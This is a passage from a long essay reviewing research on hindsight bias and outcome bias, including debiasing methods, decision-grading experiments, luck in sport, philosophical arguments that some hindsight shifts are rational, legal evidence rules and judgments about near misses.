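Updating does not explain everything. If participants had estimated each food afresh, their recalled estimates should have been about as accurate as their estimates for new foods, but they were less accurate. Participants probably still remembered something of their original numbers, which made the recalled estimates less accurate. Anchoring may also have had a subtler effect that relabelling the numbers could not detect. Kreis, Pachur and Gross (2021) accepted in their poster on the population experiment, *Hindsight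 bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, that participants might have used the answers for comparable countries as anchors. Participants also saw all the numbers before they began to recall anything, and this order may weaken anchoring.

These experiments suggest that keeping a judge ignorant of one outcome may not be enough. A historian who has never heard how a crisis ended, but has since studied twenty similar ones, could still misremember what she once thought of it. This goes beyond the data, since the experiments used populations and grams of sugar, which have known answers, and the probability of a war does not. But it fits the way people learn. They can hardly be expected to stop updating their beliefs, because the same updating that distorts their memory of an old estimate improves their next one.

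### Warnings and instructions to ignore the outcome

According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, hindsight bias arises because people do not realize how much observing an event has changed their view of the world. If they did, they could correct for the change. This lack of awareness would explain why an instruction to disregard the outcome did so little in Fischhoff's second experiment.

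Giroux and colleagues gave a more elaborate instruction in a second experiment. They asked new participants to imagine a peer of the same age and intelligence who had answered the questions two months earlier, "knowing what they knew two months ago rather than what you know today". The new participants then saw the current case and death counts and gave the answers they thought this peer would have given. Those answers were 0.47 standard deviations closer to the truth than the answers people had actually given two months earlier. The researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the groups.

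The same instruction had different results for the other components. The newcomers' ratings of foreseeability matched those from two months earlier. Canadian newcomers' ratings of inevitability also matched, but American newcomers rated the pandemic 0.44 standard deviations more inevitable than the earlier Americans had. Both American groups still thought, on the whole, that it had been avoidable.

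Warning people about hindsight bias has not worked much better. Kreis describes a 1996 study by Pohl and Hell in which participants received a full explanation of the bias, took the test again and still showed it. Other researchers told participants that the supposedly correct answers were unreliable or were another person's guesses, which seems to have reduced the bias only partially. Blank, Musch and Pohl note in their overview of the field that one early success, in a 1981 study by Hasher, Attig and Alba, was limited to trivia questions. If people learn automatically from any number that looks informative, a warning comes too late, because the knowledge they would use to reconstruct their estimate has already changed.

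Clear instructions are still worth giving, although they cannot bring back a number that someone has forgotten. The experiment that asked the same people for both kinds of judgment suggests that clear instructions can stop people from answering the wrong question about how likely an outcome was.

### Causal stories and the case for another ending

Once people know an outcome, they look for what led to it. Roese and Vohs call this *sensemaking* and link it mainly to the sense that the outcome was inevitable. The bias is stronger when people can tell a better story about how the outcome came about. In *Hindsight bias and causal attribution*, Nestler, Blank and von Collani propose a similar theory of creeping determinism, in which how inevitable an outcome seems depends on how people explain its causes.

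According to Roese and Vohs, a surprising outcome can increase hindsight bias, even though the surprise ought to remind people that they did not expect it. This happens only if they find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Someone who was astonished by the pandemic in March 2020 and then read a convincing account of how the virus spread might end up more certain that the pandemic was inevitable than someone who never wondered why it happened.

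The psychologist Robyn Dawes suggested that people thinking about the future can see that many causes might combine to produce many different results, but when they look back, they start from the one result that occurred and search for its causes. They forget that the same causes could have led to other results, so they underestimate the role of chance.

The matching remedy is to have people explain how the outcomes that did not occur could have occurred, a technique psychologists call *consider the opposite*. In 1988, Arkes and colleagues tested it on clinicians who read about a patient's symptoms and considered competing diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, Alzheimer's disease and brain injury. The clinicians then learned which diagnosis was correct. Some had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true, and they showed less hindsight bias than those who did not. Roese and Vohs say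 that some bias remained, but they give no figure for the reduction.

Slovic and Fischhoff also found, in their 1977 work on scientific experiments, that people who knew a result showed less bias when they had to explain how it could have come out the other way, though the bias did not disappear. Roese and Vohs list further successes in accounting, legal judgment and political analysis, and consider the technique consistently effective. They expect it to act on two causes of the bias. Bringing neglected facts back to mind should reduce memory distortion, and looking beyond a single causal story should reduce the sense that the outcome was inevitable.

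Imagining a different outcome can reduce or increase hindsight bias, depending on how the task is worded. Roese and Vohs give the example of an athlete who has lost a match. Thinking that she could have won tends to reduce the bias, because it keeps another result in mind. Thinking that she would have won if she had trained harder can increase it, because that thought also explains the defeat in a satisfying way. A judge who wants to reduce hindsight bias should therefore look for separate ways events could have led to other outcomes, rather than name a single mistake that would have changed the result.

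It can also be hard to know when to stop thinking of alternatives. Arkes and colleagues could compare their clinicians with others who did not know the diagnosis, and so could tell whether the exercise had returned the estimates to what they would have been without that knowledge. Someone judging a unique event usually has no such comparison. Thinking of other endings will make them look more likely, but it could make them look too likely. The same danger arises when experts unpack alternative histories of the Cuban missile crisis.

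### Why ten alternatives can be worse than two

Asking people for more alternative outcomes does not always help, because they also judge by how hard the task feels. If an explanation comes easily, they take that as a sign that the outcome was predictable. Psychologists call this feeling of ease *fluency*, and Roese and Vohs link it mainly to foreseeability.

Sanna, Schwarz and colleagues separated the content of people's thoughts from the effort of producing them. They asked some participants for two explanations, which most people can think of fairly easily, and others for ten, which most people struggle to reach. As Roese and Vohs summarize the experiments, people who listed two explanations for what had happened showed more hindsight bias than people who listed ten. When the task was to list alternatives that had not happened, people who listed two showed less bias than people who listed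 ten.

Participants who listed ten alternatives had more reasons to think that events could have gone differently. But by the seventh or eighth they were struggling, and they seem to have concluded that the alternatives were far-fetched. When the researchers encouraged participants to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, these effects disappeared. This is good evidence that the feeling of difficulty caused the effects, and not the poor quality of the later alternatives.

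Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives. The experiments they describe compared two with ten, so they do not show at what number listing alternatives starts to do harm. The limit probably also depends on the person. An epidemiologist might list six ways an outbreak could have died out in the time most people take to think of two. The results also suggest the less obvious remedy of asking for ten explanations of what *did* happen. Someone who runs out after four may start to doubt that the outcome was so easy to foresee.

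### Avoiding blame and claiming credit

People can have reasons to want an outcome to look predictable or unpredictable. Chance is uncomfortable, and people with a strong need for control or certainty show more hindsight bias than others. But a manager whose project has failed may prefer to say that nobody could have foreseen the failure, because this protects her from blame.

Several studies have found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, but others have found more. After Israel's 1999 election, for example, disappointed supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias than his victorious opponents. Roese and Vohs offer two ways to reconcile the findings. In the first, a bad outcome makes people search for causes, which makes it seem more inevitable, while their wish to avoid blame makes it seem less foreseeable. In the second, the direction of the effect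 depends on whether people felt in control. Those who did say that they could not have foreseen the failure, while bystanders say that they knew it would happen.

In the pandemic study, both Canadians and Americans rated COVID-19 as hard to foresee. This could be self-protection, but few had any responsibility for the pandemic, and they may have been right that they would have struggled to predict it.

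Roese and Vohs propose no remedy aimed at these motives. Choosing judges who had no part in the decision and nothing to lose from the verdict would remove the wish to avoid blame, but those judges could still improve their opinion of themselves by claiming to have known all along. A written forecast is a better check on that claim, if the judge made one.

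## Outcome bias: grading decisions by their results

A written forecast can show what someone expected, but people may still grade the decision by how it turned out. Suppose two people accept that an operation kills 8% of patients. One then hears that a patient died and thinks worse of the surgeon for operating. This is outcome bias rather than hindsight bias, because neither person has misjudged or misremembered the risk.

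Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether outcomes affect how people grade decisions, apart from any effect of hindsight bias. They therefore told participants the probabilities and said that the decision maker had no other relevant information. Without that second statement, participants might reasonably have taken a bad result as evidence that the decision maker had ignored a warning.

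### Operations with a stated risk of death

In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who had the operation died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. In other versions, the patient made the decision, or the condition was a liver ailment instead of a heart condition.

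Students rated the quality of thinking behind each decision. A rating of 3 meant the decision was clearly correct and the opposite would have been inexcusable, 0 meant both options were equally good, and −3 meant the decision was inexcusable.

| Decision to operate | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, physician decided | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart, patient decided | 1.00 | 0.75 |
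| Liver, physician decided | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver, patient decided | 1.05 | 0.35 |

When three pairs of cases about medical tests were included, students rated decisions that succeeded an average of 0.70 points higher than decisions that failed. The design probably made this gap smaller, because every student saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it.

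Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

Eight students is a very small sample, but a later experiment with 29 students supports the finding. The analysis included only ratings from students who said that outcomes should not matter. These students rated successful decisions 2.9 points higher on a scale from −30 to 30. They also rated the successful physicians' likely future competence 3.4 points higher out of 100, although other staff had performed the operations. Both effects are small. Among the students who thought outcomes *should* count, some treated luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician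 has good luck with his decisions".

### Gambles on a roulette wheel

A reader of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew more than the description includes, but that suspicion is less likely with a simple gamble. In another experiment, 40 students read about a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, with the result determined by a fair roulette wheel. They rated his decision on the scale from −30 to 30.

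His decision was rated 7.5 on average when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. The result of a gamble he had refused also affected his rating. If he took the $200 and then learned that the gamble would have paid off, he got 9.3, but if he learned that it would have failed, he got 15.1. Across the four sets of gambles in the experiment, the gap in ratings between good and bad results averaged 9.9 points for gambles people took and 5.0 for gambles they refused.

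Baron and Hershey suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. A death during surgery, for example, would make people think more about the operation's risk. Students' ratings of the arguments supported this for physicians' decisions to operate and for gambles taken, but not for patients' decisions, medical tests or refused gambles, so attention explains at most part of outcome bias.

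The surgery and roulette experiments compared success with failure and had no group that rated the decision without knowing the result. The whole difference in ratings could therefore come from people marking down failures. This leaves open whether knowing about a success raises ratings at all, which is the important question for a danger that people survived.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes closer to answering this. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for them both. A red card would win each of them $20, and a black card nothing. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. The students said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to let the classmate make further choices. They answered before hearing about any choices and again after hearing about two choices and their results.

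Some students read that the classmate had drawn from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. A winning red card from the mystery deck was a reason to stay with it, and a losing black card was a reason to switch. If both draws won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate decide, and one became less willing. If both lost, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 less willing. Success therefore raised students' trust even though the classmate who won had made the worse second choice.

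### The 2023 replication

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case in a preregistered study with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. When the physician chose to operate, ratings averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure (d = 1.10). When the patient chose, they averaged 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). These effects are two to three times the average for hindsight bias in the 2004 meta-analysis.

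The comparison somewhat overstates outcome bias because it compares a single scenario with an average of many. Participants also had to say whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn participants' attention to the result or led them to think it should matter.

Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants said that outcomes *should* count. Their answers averaged more than 4 on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Their ratings may reflect a different standard for judging decisions rather than a failure to apply their own. In everyday speech, a "bad decision" is often one that turned out badly. The clearest evidence of bias comes from the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count. Their ratings averaged 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure (d = 0.64), but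 this estimate is imprecise because the group was so small.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether most people would have gone ahead with the operation. Participants thought this more likely when the operation had succeeded (4.04 out of 5) than when it had failed (3.78). In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias. Participants also held the decision maker more responsible for a success than for a failure, but this did not help explain the bias.

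### Luck in sport

People who judge decisions about hypothetical patients lose nothing by being careless. In professional sport, the decisions are real, money and careers are at stake, and researchers can isolate the role of luck in some results.

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied 5,661 American football games. Coaches changed their balance of passing and running more after narrow losses than after narrow wins, although the two are equally poor predictors of future success. They also revised their attacking strategy when the defence was to blame for a loss.

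The same economists then studied basketball. Data from over 20,000 games showed that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to *The Blame Game*, an article by one of the economists in Behavioral Scientist. Yet teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had nearly identical records in the five games before and after. Coaches can hardly influence their opponents' free throws, but they were about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up when opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%. BYU's *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, an account from the economists' university, estimates that hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team each season.

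*Replication* (2023) confirmed the basketball result and found the same pattern in women's and college basketball, though in some cases it had weakened over time. A coach may also change the line-up to placate an owner or the fans, in which case the owner or the fans are showing outcome bias rather than the coach.

Soccer allows an even closer comparison between success and failure. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) examined shots that hit the frame of the goal. Of these, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away, according to their article in The Conversation. They matched each scoring shot with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot. The scorers received much higher match ratings from journalists and more playing time in the next match, but did not go on to play better.

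In *Skin Tone Penalties*, Woo-Mora and Kamel (2026) measured this kind of reward using over 76,000 shots. Narrowly scoring instead of narrowly missing raised a player's match rating by about 0.57 standard deviations, with a larger increase for light-skinned players (0.81) than for dark-skinned ones (0.45). However, these ratings come from an algorithm that counts goals, so a lucky goal raises them even if nobody has misjudged the player. The extra playing time that Gauriot and Page found is better evidence of bias, because a coach should care about how players will perform next.

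Luck can also affect whether people lose their jobs. Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, measured luck in European soccer by injuries to opposing players and found that it significantly affected whether clubs dismissed their managers.

### From a good grade to a lower risk estimate

A generous grade could later lead someone to underestimate the risk. Suppose a developer's analysts give a new system a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster would do 19 times as much harm as a smooth release would do good, so the release is worthwhile only if the risk is below 5%. The developer releases the system anyway, and no disaster occurs. Reviewers who know about the 10% estimate praise the decision because it went well.

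Years later, a newcomer reads the review. She cannot tell whether the analysts' 10% was right or a rival estimate of 2% was, so she gives them equal weight, for an average of 6%. Her estimate could then change in two steps:

- **The uneventful release.** This had a 98% chance of happening if the risk was 2%, and a 90% chance if it was 10%. It is slight evidence for the lower figure, and properly reduces her average to 5.8%.
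- **The praise.** She assumes that sensible reviewers would seldom praise a reckless release, and treats their praise as three times as likely if the risk was 2% as if it was 10%. Her average falls to 3.9%.

The second step is a mistake if the reviewers would have praised any release that went well. Their praise then adds nothing to the fact that no disaster occurred, so she has counted that fact twice. At 5.8% she would oppose another release with the same risk, but at 3.9% she would support it. Approval given before the release could have been separate evidence that the risk was low.

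Experiments support the first part of this story, that people praise a risky decision more when it succeeds. The 8% risk of death in the heart case is close to the developer's 10%. The idea that the newcomer infers a lower risk from the praise is speculative, and the factor of three is only an illustration. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues asked people to estimate the risk again after grading the decision.

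One older study gives some reason to doubt that grades of a decision strongly influence probability judgments. Baron and Hershey describe work by Mitchell and Kalb (1981), in which nurses read about lapses such as leaving a bed rail down. Reading that a patient had been harmed changed the nurses' judgments of both the probability of harm and the responsibility of the nurse at fault. But among nurses who read about the same outcome, the two judgments were not significantly correlated. A strong influence would probably have produced a correlation. Responsibility is not quite the same as the quality of a decision, though, so the study does not rule out such an influence.

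In a model by Lefgren and colleagues, an outcome distorts a coach's beliefs directly, without his first grading the decision. The coach uses the score to update the odds that his game plan is the right one. He then multiplies those odds by an extra factor if he won, or divides them by it if he lost, even though winning or losing adds no information beyond the score. He therefore counts the result twice, as the newcomer did. The coaches' choices fit the model, but the economists inferred the distortion from those choices and did not ask coaches for probabilities.

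In a 2005 experiment by Ratner and Herbst, described by Lefgren and colleagues, most students chose the investment with the clearly higher expected return. Of those who then had a bad result, 23% switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% of those who had a good result. Luck can therefore change the next choice, though the lucky students were right to keep their investment.

In *Outcome bias in self-evaluations*, Meier, Flepp and colleagues (2022) found that Swiss learner drivers who narrowly passed the theory exam were less likely to pass the practical exam months later than those who had narrowly failed. A lucky pass may have made drivers complacent, but those who failed may simply have benefited from extra study before retaking the theory exam. Experiments on near misses test more directly whether a lucky escape makes a danger seem smaller.

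## When an outcome is good evidence about the earlier risk

People can be right to raise their estimate of a risk after a disaster, because outcomes are evidence. Someone who never changed their mind because of an outcome would learn nothing from experience. It is hard to work out which beliefs an outcome should change, and by how much.

Suppose the player with the box of two dice, one fair and one loaded, had thrown a six. A six is three times as likely from the loaded die, so the probability that she drew that die rises from 1/2 to 3/4. An observer's estimate of the chance she faced should then rise from 1/3 to 5/12 (¾ × ½ + ¼ × 1/6). But the warranted probability is still 1/3, because the observer knows what evidence she had and can calculate what it supported. He would be biased if he now said that she should have expected a six with a probability of 5/12.

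Hardly anyone disputes that outcomes are evidence about chances. In *Finding Error*, an article on evidence law, Sanchirico (2003) compares this inference to deciding that a horse is fast after it wins a race. There is more disagreement about whether outcomes are also evidence about what it was reasonable to think beforehand, or about what people did think.

### Hedden's argument

Hedden argues that an outcome is often evidence about what it was reasonable to think. He counts a judge as showing hindsight bias if she thinks the earlier evidence supported an event more strongly once she knows that the event happened. This definition leaves open whether she is being irrational. His argument that she often isn't has four steps:

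1. A later judge is usually unsure how strongly the evidence available at the time supported the event.
2. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it. An event is therefore more likely to happen when the evidence strongly supports it than when the evidence supports it weakly.
3. If strong support makes the event more likely, then the event makes it more likely that the support was strong. This follows from the rules of probability, under which relevance always runs both ways.
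4. A judge who learns that the event happened should therefore raise her estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence supported it.

Someone judging a past risk can be unsure in the way step 1 describes because she has not seen all the evidence. A juror in a derailment case reads a short file, and no file could convey everything a long-time railway employee has seen and heard on the track. The derailment is some evidence that what the employee saw and heard included warning signs.

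Someone can also have all the evidence and be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines a person who has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two versions of a step in the statistical analysis is correct. One version gives someone exposed to the chemical a 99.9% probability of developing the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. She thinks the two versions are equally likely to be correct, so her estimate is 50%. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, she should become 99.9% confident that the first version is the correct way to analyze the data. Her estimate of the probability that the data had supported all along should then rise to about 99.8%.

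Step 2 has exceptions. Hedden mentions an evil demon who plants misleading evidence, and a surprise attack may be a more realistic example. Attackers try to hide their preparations, so a successful attack is some evidence that the warning signs were weak.

Bronfman's *Rationality in Hindsight* supports step 2 by comparing good reasoning to an expert. Suppose you and a skilled lawyer have read the same documents, and you are unsure whether they make a ruling lawful. Learning that the lawyer thinks the ruling is lawful should make you more confident that it is. Learning that flawless reasoning from those documents leads to the same conclusion should raise your confidence at least as much, since even a skilled lawyer sometimes misses a connection.

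Bronfman also considers the complaint that it is unfair to criticize a forecaster because of a fact she could not have known. It would be unfair to criticize her for not knowing the outcome, but the outcome can still be evidence that she reasoned badly. Similarly, a bridge's collapse can be evidence of an error in the engineer's calculations, even though the engineer could not have known it would collapse.

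Another objection is that a perfectly rational person would never be unsure what her evidence supports, so a shift that depends on such doubt cannot be perfectly rational. Hedden replies with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A flawless reasoner proves a theorem and then learns that someone has put a drug in her coffee that makes 99% of people commit subtle logical errors without noticing. She should doubt her proof, although it is correct. Hedden adds that people who fall short of the ideal still have to allow for their own mistakes. That second reply is enough for human judges. In *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, Hedden and Dorst (2021) argue more broadly that almost all evidence is partly evidence about what it is rational to think given your evidence.

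Hedden's argument supports a shift in a certain direction but not of any particular size. He accepts that people can shift too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

### What psychologists had already allowed for

*Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), by the philosopher Mikkel Gerken, defends the psychologists. Gerken restates Hedden's main points as two principles and argues that researchers often recognize them, use them in their explanations and design studies around them. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases.

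In their 1988 work on outcome bias, Baron and Hershey wrote that a bad outcome can properly count against a decision when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not. They observed that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. They designed their own experiments to rule out this hidden knowledge, and noted that Fischhoff had asked his students about people who had exactly the same information, apart from the ending.

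Hershey and Baron (1992) made a complaint like Hedden's against their own field, arguing that studies of how people judge decisions by outcomes had failed to show that doing so is a bias. Lipshitz (1995) replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* that their criticism rested on a logical fallacy and that researchers could study the habit without settling whether it was a bias.

When everyone is given the same information, they cannot use the outcome to infer missing evidence, but they may still be unsure what the evidence they have supports. A student who read the Gurkha passage, for example, may not have known how much mountain terrain matters in a war. The reported outcome gave her some reason to think that the facts favouring it mattered more than she had assumed. Hedden's argument therefore applies better to Fischhoff's first experiment than to the surgery and roulette experiments, in which Baron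 and Hershey stated the probabilities.

### Random and false endings

Fischhoff assigned the endings at random, and most of them were false, so an ending was not evidence about the war. But the students did not know this and had no obvious reason to distrust the last sentence of a history passage, so they could be misled by a false ending without reasoning badly.

Random assignment shows that the reported ending caused the shift. When the students had to predict the answers of people who did not know the ending, the shift also made them less accurate. Whether they reasoned badly depends on what they had reason to believe and how they understood the question. A stricter experiment would tell participants that a lottery had chosen the ending. An ideal judge would then ignore the ending, so any shift would be a bias.

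The experiments that presented the correct answers as unreliable or as another person's guesses came close to this, and some bias seems to have remained. The remaining bias is harder to justify, though another person's guess still provides some weak evidence.

### Remembering one's own probability

In his newsletter *Stranger Apologies*, Dorst applies the same reasoning to people's memories of their own opinions. He argues that people who trust their own judgment but are unsure how confident they were *should* remember having been more confident in things that turned out to be true.

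Suppose a woman once estimated how likely a ceasefire was to last a year. She is now unsure whether she was 50% or 70% confident that it would, and thinks the two equally likely, so she estimates her earlier confidence at 60%. Then she learns that the ceasefire lasted. If she trusts her earlier judgment, she thinks the ceasefire was more likely to last if she had been 70% confident than if she had been 50% confident. The probability that she had been 70% confident rises from 50% to 58.3% (0.35/0.60), and her estimate rises to 61.7%.

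The shift is small because she was only slightly unsure. If she had been torn between 30% and 90%, her best estimate would again have started at 60%, but it would have risen to 75%. A formula covers both cases if she treats her earlier confidence as well calibrated, meaning that things she was 70% confident in happen 70% of the time. If X is her earlier confidence, then

rise in her estimate = variance of X ÷ average of X.

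The variance is the average squared distance of the possible values from their mean. In the first case it is 0.01, so her estimate should move by 0.01/0.6, or about 1.7 percentage points. In the second it is 0.09, which gives 15 points. If she knows exactly how confident she was, the variance is zero and her estimate should not move.

The usual objection is that you should not answer a question about what you believed in the past with what you believe now. Sanchirico accepts that outcomes can be evidence about what *other* people knew, but he thinks it is irrational to use an outcome to work out what you would have thought without it. *Hindsight Evidence*, by the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin, calls this kind of shift in judgment "always and everywhere irrational". A forecaster who remembers having been more confident than they were in each event that happened will also seem to have a better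 record than they earned.

The objection is right when the forecast was recorded, since the only correct answer is then the recorded number. But the woman in the example is using what she knows today to estimate how confident she was in the past, as a historian would. She is now certain that the ceasefire lasted, yet she says she was about 62% confident, so she is not replacing her old opinion with her new one.

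Dorst's argument also works without a hidden opinion behind the number she gave, because forgetting that number would leave her just as unsure what she had thought. If the argument is right, shifts should be larger when people are less sure what they thought, and in August 2024 he presented new experiments under the title *Ambiguity Drives Hindsight Bias*.

### When a bad result is informative

Courts have to decide whether outcomes count as evidence. Wittlin begins with *Sherrod v. Berry*, in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer described a quick movement, as if the man were going for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this, and a search found no weapon. Most of the appeal judges ruled that the jury should not learn that the driver had been unarmed, because the officer had not known it. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the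 jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

Wittlin's test is whether the outcome is more likely on one side's account than on the other's. She illustrates it with 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad. Three-quarters of the good decisions turn out well, and three-quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. Before learning how a decision turned out, a juror should think there is a 50% chance that it was bad. A bad result raises that to 75%, because 75 of the 100 bad results came from bad decisions. A good result lowers it to 25%.

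In that example, good and bad results are equally informative, but when disasters are rare, a disaster is much more informative than an uneventful result. Suppose that reckless decisions end in disaster 10% of the time and sound ones 1% of the time, and that a judge initially thinks the two kinds of decision equally likely. A disaster raises the probability that the decision was reckless from 50% to about 91%, while an uneventful result lowers it only to about 48%.

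An outcome is more useful when the judge cannot see what the decision maker knew. If a clear video had shown the driver's movement, the missing weapon would have added much less. Sanchirico gives two conditions for using an outcome to judge what someone else knew. The person must have been in a position to know about the risk, and must now be unable or unwilling to say everything they knew. A microwave maker may meet both. If one of its ovens explodes in a customer's kitchen, it becomes more likely that others had exploded in the company's laboratory. But the explosion cannot show that a customer who knew nothing about the oven's design should have expected it.

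Once a judge knows what the risk was, the outcome provides no further evidence about it. Wittlin imagines a father who looks after his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette, with a 52.6% chance of losing. Where the ball landed does not affect whether that risk was acceptable, and a judge who is more lenient because the father won is showing outcome bias.

The severity of an outcome can matter too. An adviser who promised a safe investment and lost 2% of the money may have been competent, but a loss of 99% suggests incompetence or worse. More severe outcomes are not always more informative, however. A sponge left inside a patient is stronger evidence of a careless surgical team than a fatal heart attack after the operation, because careful teams almost never leave sponges behind but do sometimes lose patients to heart attacks.

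Hedden worries that attempts to reduce hindsight bias, including asking people to consider the opposite, may also remove legitimate learning. Wittlin sees little danger of this, because a juror who thinks about how else events could have gone is estimating how likely the actual outcome was under each side's account. The juror needs that estimate to weigh the outcome correctly. Wittlin's reply is convincing for that technique, but it does not apply to hiding outcomes from jurors altogether, which removes the evidence along with the bias.

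### How far an ideal judge would move

To separate learning from bias, we can compare how far real judges shift their estimates after learning the outcome with how far an ideal judge would, given the same knowledge and the same question. Any shift beyond the ideal is bias, and a smaller shift means the judges learned too little from the outcome.

Sanchirico proposed an experiment in which the ideal shift can be calculated. The researcher fills one urn with 75 red balls and 25 black ones, and another with 25 red and 75 black. A coin toss selects one of the urns. One group watches the researcher draw a ball and put it back, while a second group waits outside. The second group then returns, and everyone watches a second draw, which produces a red ball.

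Before the public draw, the second group should think it 50% likely that the first group saw a red ball. A red public draw makes it 75% likely that the urn is the mostly red one, so the probability that the first group also saw red rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. People in the first group should have been 75% confident that the urn was mostly red if they saw red, and 25% confident if they saw black. The second group's average estimate of the first group's confidence should therefore rise from 50% to about 56%. If the second group's average estimate were 65%, about 9 points of the 15-point rise would be bias.

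Sometimes the ideal shift is zero. Wittlin describes a 1998 study by Kelman, Fallas and Folger in which people could easily calculate the earlier probability. Learning the outcome did not change their estimates, which is the ideal response. The ideal shift was also zero for Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles, but participants' ratings moved considerably. Those ratings are some of the clearest evidence of bias, although participants were judging the quality of a decision rather than the probability of an outcome.

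For most experiments on hindsight bias, we can only estimate how unsure people would need to have been for their shifts to be reasonable. In Fischhoff's first experiment, each event had four possible endings, so the average starting probability was 25%. The average rise was 10.8 points. By the formula above, an ideal reader would raise her estimate that much if she were torn between thinking the passage supported a probability of about 9% and thinking it supported about 41%. That is a lot of doubt, but not an absurd amount for a student who knows little about colonial wars.

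The students' recall in the Nixon study is harder to justify. According to the lines fitted to its data, students who had given an event a 40% chance remembered saying about 69% if it happened. For that to be reasonable, they would need to have thought it equally likely that they had said about 6% or about 74%. Few people could be so unsure of their own forecast, though ordinary forgetting may account for some of the gap.

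These calculations are rough, because neither study measured how unsure people were. Studies of legal judgments have a similar problem. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, 24% of people who did not know the outcome thought that a city should take a precaution against flooding caused by its drawbridge, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had happened held the city liable for not taking it. Sanchirico points out that the city had operated the bridge for months, so jurors could reasonably infer from the flood that the city had known of the danger. Nobody can say how much of the 33-point gap this inference justifies, because the experiment did not establish how much jurors thought the city knew.

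Few studies compare how much people change their judgments after learning an outcome with how much they should. Sanchirico complained in 2003 that researchers had at best controlled for the legitimate part of the change, when they should also have studied it directly. He warned that removing hindsight bias could make judgments worse. If jurors infer too little from an accident about what a manufacturer knew, the bias may bring them closer to the right answer.

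## Non-events and near misses

A catastrophe that people escaped is a non-event, unlike the flood in the drawbridge experiment or the British victory in Nepal. Psychologists have studied judgments of non-events much less than judgments of events, and their results suggest that hindsight bias is weaker for non-events.

### Hindsight about things that did not happen

In their 1991 meta-analysis, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that people shifted their estimates more after learning that an event had happened than after learning that it had not. They took this as a sign that the bias comes mainly from how people process information rather than from what they want to believe. If people only wanted to look wise, the shifts should be equal, because having "known" that a war would not come looks as wise as having known that it would.

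Later research has done little to measure the difference. None of the five main findings in the 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues compares events with non-events. In a 2023 experiment on dating couples, only news of a breakup clearly shifted people's ratings, which hints at a difference if staying together counts as a non-event.

The table gives the share of students in each group of Fischhoff and Beyth's Nixon study whose remembered forecasts moved mostly towards the outcome. Without bias, this share would be about half.

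| Trip and delay before recall | Share moving towards the outcome, for things that happened | Share moving towards the outcome, for things that did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| China, two weeks | 71% | 65% |
| Soviet Union, two weeks | 64% | 62% |
| China, several months (psychology class) | 81% | 41% |
| Soviet Union, several months (same psychology class) | 86% | 38% |
| Soviet Union, several months (students who answered by post) | 85% | 71% |

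The overall difference between events and non-events was statistically significant, but most of it came from the psychology class. About 60% of those students tended to remember giving higher probabilities to things that did not happen, which is the reverse of hindsight bias. The share of students who showed hindsight bias for non-events did not increase with delay. It was 64% after two weeks and 51% after several months, a drop that could be due to chance.

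Fischhoff and Beyth had not expected the asymmetry. They suggested that people may hardly notice non-events, and cited the historian E. H. Carr's remark that history is mostly a record of what people did. Their other explanations apply only to Nixon's trips. Many observers had expected more from the trips than came of them, so some of the non-events were memorable surprises. The students had also made their forecasts when Nixon might still have cancelled. If they later forgot that doubt, as they may have, it would have raised all the probabilities they remembered giving.

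Low probabilities complicate matters further, because people seldom thought that the catastrophes they survived were likely. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted for non-events, the typical remembered probability was 7 percentage points plus 0.63 times the original. A forecast of 40% therefore became about 32%, but one of 10% became about 13%. Remembered and original forecasts matched at about 19%, and below that, students typically remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Ordinary forgetting could explain this, since someone who has forgotten saying 2% can err upwards by much more than downwards.

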